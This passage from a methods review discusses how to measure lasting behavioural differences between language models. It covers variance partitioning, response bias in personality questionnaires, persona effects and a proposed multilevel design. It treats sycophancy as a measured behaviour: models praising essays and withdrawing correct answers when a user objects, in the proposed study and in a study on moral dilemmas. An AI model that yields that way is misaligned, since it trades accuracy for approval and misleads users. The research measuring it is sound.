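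Removing the noise can strengthen a correlation, as it did above from 0.43 to 0.57, so two studies of the same model can disagree just because they used different temperatures. The response at temperature zero may also be unrepresentative. A model that yields 45% of the time when sampled could yield every time or never at temperature zero, depending on which token is slightly more probable. The researcher would count that all-or-nothing response as a lasting interaction between the model and the context. Kriegmair and Wulff found that, in all ten of their models, averages of sampled ratings agreed better with human ratings than deterministic ratings did.

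Researchers need at least two samples for each combination of model and context. Even at a higher temperature, a single sample doesn't let them distinguish the interaction between model and context from noise. Repeated samples provide more information about that combination but do not replace additional models.

### A design for praise and yielding

A researcher could test whether models that praise more also yield more by using 40 instruction-tuned models, with at most two from any lineage. Open models are preferable because their weights can't change during the study. Each model would receive the same 30 system prompts, drawn from those that developers actually use and including an empty one. Invented, extreme personas would make r_con easier to estimate, but users rarely encounter such contexts.

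In each context, the model would comment on the same ten essays and answer the same ten factual questions, and the user would object after each correct answer. A pilot should remove questions that some models get wrong. Each essay and question would have its own conversation, and the researcher would run the whole set three times at the same nonzero temperature. This would take 1,800 conversations per model, far fewer than the 523,750 responses per model that Serapio-García and colleagues collected.

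Two judge models from lineages outside the sample would rate the praise. A program would score yielding by checking whether the final answer is still correct, so a judge's preferences couldn't affect both scores.

The data table would have one row for each repetition, with the average praise for the ten essays and the number of answers withdrawn. In brms, the analysis could look like this:

```r
praise_model <- bf(
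  praise ~ (1 | l | lineage) + (1 | m | model) +
    (1 | c | context) + (1 | mc | model:context),
  family = gaussian()
)
yield_model <- bf(
  yielded | trials(10) ~ (1 | l | lineage) + (1 | m | model) +
    (1 | c | context) + (1 | mc | model:context),
  family = binomial()
)
fit <- brm(praise_model + yield_model + set_rescor(FALSE),
           data = runs, chains = 4)
```

The labels work as they do in the great tit model, but now give a correlation at each level. There is no sample correlation to estimate because praise and yielding come from separate conversations. Adding the lineage and model covariance matrices in each posterior sample and calculating the correlation from the sum gives r_ind for the whole set of models. The `model` correlation alone describes differences between models of the same lineage.

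Lin advises researchers to choose the unit of analysis in advance and to report the number of clusters and how much of the variance they explain. For language models, that means reporting the numbers of lineages, models and contexts, and the variance share and correlation at each level.

If lineage accounts for 80% of the lasting differences, the 40 models provide about as much information as 24 unrelated ones. With the values in the worked example, the 95% interval would be roughly −0.3 to 0.5 for r_ind and 0.45 to 0.85 for r_con. The study would probably show that the two behaviors are more closely linked across contexts than across models, but it could not show whether r_ind is positive. More samples or system prompts would hardly narrow the interval for r_ind, so any remaining budget would be better spent on models from new lineages.

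## What studies of language models show so far

None of the seven studies described below estimates both an among-model and a within-model correlation for the same two behaviors. Three divide the variance in one behavior at a time, and the other four correlate answers at a single level or pool several levels. They still show how large the lasting differences between models can be, and that most differences on personality questionnaires are habits of answering rather than traits.

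### How much of the variance belongs to the model

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 responses to each wording from every model. One wording gave the model a creative persona, and another only added typing errors. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response. They analyzed originality and the number of ideas separately, dividing the variance in each into parts due to the model, the wording, the interaction between the two, and repeated sampling from the same model with the same wording.

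In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge which of two responses better fitted a written set of values, without being told which models had written the responses. In one experiment, they combined five models with five system prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored each of the 25 combinations.

The word-rating study by Kriegmair and Wulff is much larger, with 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words on 14 scales. Each word serves as a context. The table shows the variance shares from all three studies.

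| Score | Model | Context | Model-by-context | Repeated sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of ideas | 41% | 36% | 12% | 11% |
| Number of ideas | 51% | 4% | 11% | 34% |
| Fit to a set of values | 21% | 79% | – | – |
| Word ratings (average of 14 scales) | – | 32% | 17% | – |

For the word ratings, model and sample together account for the remaining 51% of the variance. Chang and colleagues divided all the variance between model and persona, so their figures include no separate interaction between the two.

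The context share ranges from 4% to 79%, largely because the studies used different contexts and behaviors. A model given a Taoist persona should express different values from one given a corporate persona, whereas Haase and colleagues did not intend any of their wordings to change the number of ideas. The model shares are also less certain than they look. Haase and colleagues give an interval of only 40% to 42% for the model share in originality, but they calculated it by resampling responses from the same 12 models, so another 12 could give a very different figure. Chang and colleagues conclude from their 21% that models have dispositions that persist across prompts, which is plausible, but they had only five models.

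Kriegmair and Wulff were most interested in the 17% due to interactions between model and word. This share ranged from 4.8% for ratings of how pleasant words are to 34% for ratings of their association with gender. It stayed below 0.04% in simulated data without any interaction, so chance can't explain the shares found in the real data.

They call the model effect "bias" and the interaction "individuality", although r_ind depends on the model effect. A model that rates all words as more moral than other models do may be judging leniently or may just tend to pick high numbers. If the scale always runs in the same direction, the ratings can't distinguish the two.

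Kriegmair and Wulff also provide some evidence of a nonzero interaction correlation (r_int) between at least some scales. They predicted each model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13. Depending on the model, these predictions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as predictions from other models' unusual ratings. A model that rates a word as unusually immoral may therefore also rate it as unusually unpleasant. The result does not show which scales are linked or how strongly. It also concerns particular words, so it does not show that models that give higher morality ratings overall also give higher ratings on another scale.

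### Recognizable models and pooled correlations

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. They trained classifiers on four of the five rounds to identify which model had produced each set of answers, then tested them on the remaining round. The classifiers were right about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. When the classifiers were trained on one language and tested on the other, the best accuracies were 78% and 73%.

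Models answer questionnaires in lasting, recognizable ways, but a classifier can recognize a model by any stable habit, including a preference for high numbers. The classifier could identify the model 67% to 78% of the time just from which questions had no valid answer. After up to five attempts per question, DeepSeek-V3.2 had no valid answer for 38% of questions, compared with 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

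Shao and colleagues also calculated correlations between 20 questionnaire scores, such as agreeableness and social dominance. They pooled all 90 administrations (nine models, two languages and five rounds), so the raw correlations mix differences between models, effects of language and chance. A correlation would need to be about 0.21 to be statistically significant with 90 independent observations, but about 0.67 with nine. Because the rounds nearly repeat each other, the real sample size for a question about models is much closer to nine. Shao and colleagues present the resulting network of correlations as descriptive, and it should not be read as a set of syndromes.

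### Testing for response bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested whether lasting differences between models' questionnaire answers reflect traits or *response bias*. Response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of a scale, or to pick one labeled option, regardless of the item's content.

The test works because many questionnaires measure the same trait with items worded in opposite directions. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is *forward-keyed* because agreeing with it indicates high neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" is *reverse-keyed* because agreeing with it indicates low neuroticism. A neurotic respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second, but a respondent who prefers high numbers will agree with both.

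On a scale from 1 to 5, let t be a model's trait level and b its bias. Apart from chance errors, its average answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are

F = t + b

V = 6 − t + b

A model with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. Across models, the covariance between the two averages is

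cov(F, V) = var(b) − var(t)

If models differ mainly in the trait, F and V are negatively correlated, and if they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are independent, both averages have a variance of var(t) + var(b), and the share of this variance due to bias is

bias share = (1 + r_FV) / 2

where r_FV is the correlation between F and V. The sign of the test doesn't depend on that independence, because any covariance between trait and bias cancels out of cov(F, V).

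Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. They presented each item in a new conversation, at temperature zero and with no persona, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

| Trait | r_FV across models (95% interval) | r_FV across people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.83) | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 (0.45 to 0.77) | −0.74 |
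| Extraversion | 0.81 (0.69 to 0.88) | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 (0.42 to 0.75) | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 (0.51 to 0.80) | −0.82 |

Bias therefore accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because Meyer and colleagues treated different sizes of the same model family as independent, but all five correlations are far from zero.

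Excluding the five models that gave the same number to every item lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still puts the bias share at about 78% to 87%. Removing the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the results. This check matters because models might misread negated items such as "I don't worry", which would look like bias.

Larger models were only slightly less biased, and none of these trends was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones. The proprietary models' typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The correlation between F and V was weaker but still positive among the proprietary models, though ten models are too few for a firm conclusion.

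The 85% bias share is a share of the differences between models, not of any one model's answer. If training made all models equally agreeable, the trait would vary little, and even a modest bias would account for most of the remaining variation. In these data, however, the estimated trait levels clustered near the middle of the scale, which gives little sign that the models all share a strong trait.

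Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Researchers usually treat a scale as reliable if its items correlate after reversing the scores of reverse-keyed items. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, a model that tends to choose high numbers scores high on every item, so the bias makes the item scores consistent. On a balanced scale, the same model scores high on half the items and low on the other half.

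Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, including measures of willingness to take risks. In models, the average correlation between items was 0.61 when all or nearly all items were forward-keyed, and close to zero when the keying was balanced. Across the 29 measures, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

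Behavioral tasks had the same problem. In a choice between two lotteries, a model may prefer whichever is labeled B. If B is always the riskier one, the model will look consistently willing to take risks.

### How a shared bias imitates a syndrome

These results have a direct consequence for r_ind. Suppose a researcher gives many models two forward-keyed scales, one for each of two traits, and each model has the same bias on both. Apart from chance, the scores are

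x = t_x + b

y = t_y + b

If the traits are unrelated to each other and to the bias, the covariance between the scores is var(b). With equal trait variances, the correlation is var(b)/(var(t) + var(b)), which is the bias share. If bias accounts for 85% of the variation between models on each scale, r_ind will be 0.85 even though the traits are unrelated. If the traits were perfectly negatively correlated, it would still be 0.70.

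Giving every model the same 30 system prompts would remove the effects of context but not the bias, which persists across contexts and becomes part of each model's effect. More contexts and samples would only give a more precise estimate of 0.85. The data on field crickets that stayed at one burrow had the same problem.

Reverse-keyed items reduce the effect of bias. If a fraction p of a scale's items is reverse-keyed, the bias adds (1 − 2p)·b to the score instead of b. The table shows the apparent r_ind between two unrelated traits when bias would account for 85% of the variation on fully forward-keyed scales.

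| Reverse-keyed items on each scale | Same bias on both scales | Biases correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 25% | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters because a model's bias can change from one measure to another. Meyer and colleagues found it most stable within a single questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and behavioral tasks. The value of 0.85 is therefore most realistic for two scales from the same questionnaire, and the bias should have less effect on a correlation between a questionnaire and a task.

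Meyer and colleagues also suggest balancing by reversing the response scale for half the items, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly disagree". This would take less work than writing new items, but they have not tested it. They did try reversing the scale for all items at once, which did not solve the problem.

The study's data could provide a first estimate of r_ind without this bias. The bias cancels in (F − V)/2 + 3, which estimates each model's trait level. One could correlate these estimates for two traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, across the 56 models, after accounting for model families. But in this condition each model answered only in its default state and at temperature zero, so the data can't provide a within-model correlation for comparison.

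### Personas that move several constructs at once

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) provides evidence on correlations across contexts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė started with a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about work engagement, job performance and attitudes toward change. They then gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and job role, and had each model answer the survey as each employee.

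The survey's 12 subscales should each measure something distinct. To check this, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė took each pair of subscales and computed the ratio of the correlations between items from different subscales to the correlations between items from the same subscale. If this ratio is above 0.85, researchers usually conclude that the two subscales do not measure distinct things. The ratio was above 0.85 for 33% of the pairs among the employees and for 67% on average among the simulated employees. Only one of the 37 models did as well as the real sample.

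Like Serapio-García and colleagues' correlations, these describe differences between personas within one model. They suggest that a persona can raise or lower scores on several constructs together, which would produce a high r_con. The comparison with people is inexact because the employees answered only once, so their correlations are raw.

Changing one detail of a profile gives more direct evidence, because the researchers know what caused the scores to change together. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed a manager into a non-manager, or the reverse, and left everything else the same. This shifted the subscale scores by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, about as much as real managers and non-managers differed, and nearly always in the same direction as the real difference. Changing the person's gender shifted the scores by only 0.06 standard deviations.

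It is less clear why the subscales merged. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize "persona-collapse", in which a model treats a profile as a single direction, such as "hardworking", and answers everything accordingly. They also hypothesize that a model may settle on an answer such as 4 early on and keep using it for similar items. All 68 items were in one prompt, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. Splitting the survey into separate prompts changed the scores noticeably, but they did not check whether it made the subscales more distinct.

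The audit also compares answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. These were negatively correlated in all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė retested, as they are in people, whereas Meyer and colleagues found a positive correlation.

The two results are compatible because they describe different levels. Within one model, a stable bias is the same for every persona and can't create a correlation between personas. The personas differ in the trait they express, which moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions. Between models, the biases differ and can outweigh the differences in traits. The correlation also reversed sign between levels in the example of the four invented birds. Part of the contrast between the two results may still come from the study designs, because the audit used mostly newer and larger models, different questionnaires and one long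 prompt instead of separate conversations.

Each persona's answers were also fairly reproducible. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models answer as the same people 20 times, the repeatability of the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87. Because this is the repeatability of personas within a model, it shows that a model plays the same employee in much the same way each time, but not that models differ from one another.

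### Whether self-descriptions predict behavior

Even without response bias, a questionnaire is of limited use if its scores are unrelated to behavior. *The Personality Illusion* examined whether the two are related in 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which is a current model. The researchers gave each model personality questionnaires, a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of social bias, and factual questions with confidence ratings. To measure sycophancy, they checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

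Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction expected from human studies, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that models' self-descriptions do not reliably predict what the models do.

This conclusion applies only within models. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each model, using its answers under three default system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. This tested whether a model takes more risks under settings in which it also describes itself as more extraverted, whereas the human predictions come mostly from comparing different people. The absence of an association within models does not rule out one among them, just as the absence of a within-individual correlation in ants did not rule out a strong among-individual one.

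Each model's self-descriptions also probably varied too little to predict much, since the same study found that instruction tuning makes trait scores more stable. The study estimated the effects of several traits from 27 outputs per model, which came from only nine combinations of prompt and temperature. With so few distinct conditions, many of the significant associations (24% of those tested) may be false positives.

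Larger models did somewhat better. The share of associations in the expected direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only the Qwen3-235B result was clearly above 50%, and one such result among 12 models could easily be due to chance.

The study's persona experiment is stronger evidence. Telling models to be agreeable greatly increased their agreeableness on the questionnaire but had almost no effect on sycophancy (a coefficient of 0.03, P = 0.67). This comparison across contexts suggests that r_con is close to zero for this pair. Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, found that personas affected questionnaire answers and social media posts together. This may be because writing a post in character is much like describing the character, whereas giving in to a user over a moral dilemma is not. If so, we can infer little about other behavior from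 a high correlation across personas between two kinds of self-description.

### The case for lasting dispositions

These results don't show that language models have no dispositions, as Meyer and colleagues themselves warn. Many questionnaire items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a body and a social life, so they may be poor measures of what differs between models. Some models could still be reliably more cautious or more critical than others.

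The word ratings support this view. Kriegmair and Wulff removed each model's general tendency to rate high or low before calculating the 17% due to individual words, so a preference for high numbers can't explain this share. A tendency to use the ends of the scale could still explain some of it, because a model with that tendency would rate good words higher and bad words lower than other models do. But this tendency would not easily explain a model's unusual judgments of particular words that other models rate alike.

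The clearest evidence for lasting differences in behavior comes from the number of ideas models produced in Haase and colleagues' study. A bias toward one end of a rating scale can't inflate this count, and more than half of its variance lay between models. The differences may come partly from each provider's default settings, which Haase and colleagues left unchanged, but they are still lasting differences between the products people use.

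The same study also comes closest to allowing a correlation at every level, because each response has a score for both originality and number of ideas. With the published variance shares, the raw correlation between the two would be

r_P = 0.46·r_ind + 0.12·r_con + 0.11·r_int + 0.19·r_sam

Differences between models would therefore influence it more than differences at any other level. A few of the averages suggest that r_ind is negative. Gemini 3 Pro's ideas were the most original, but it gave the fewest, about 14 per response. The ideas from the version of Qwen 3 235B that reasons before answering were slightly more original than the standard version's, but it gave 30 per response instead of 48.

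Someone with the data could fit a bivariate model to find out. The analysis should account for idea length because the automatic scorer tended to rate longer ideas as more original (r = 0.35), although Haase and colleagues found that adjusting for length hardly changed how the models ranked. The main obstacle is again the small number of models. If r_ind were −0.5, 12 unrelated models would give a 95% interval of about −0.83 to 0.10, and these 12 came from only eight developers, so they may not be independent.
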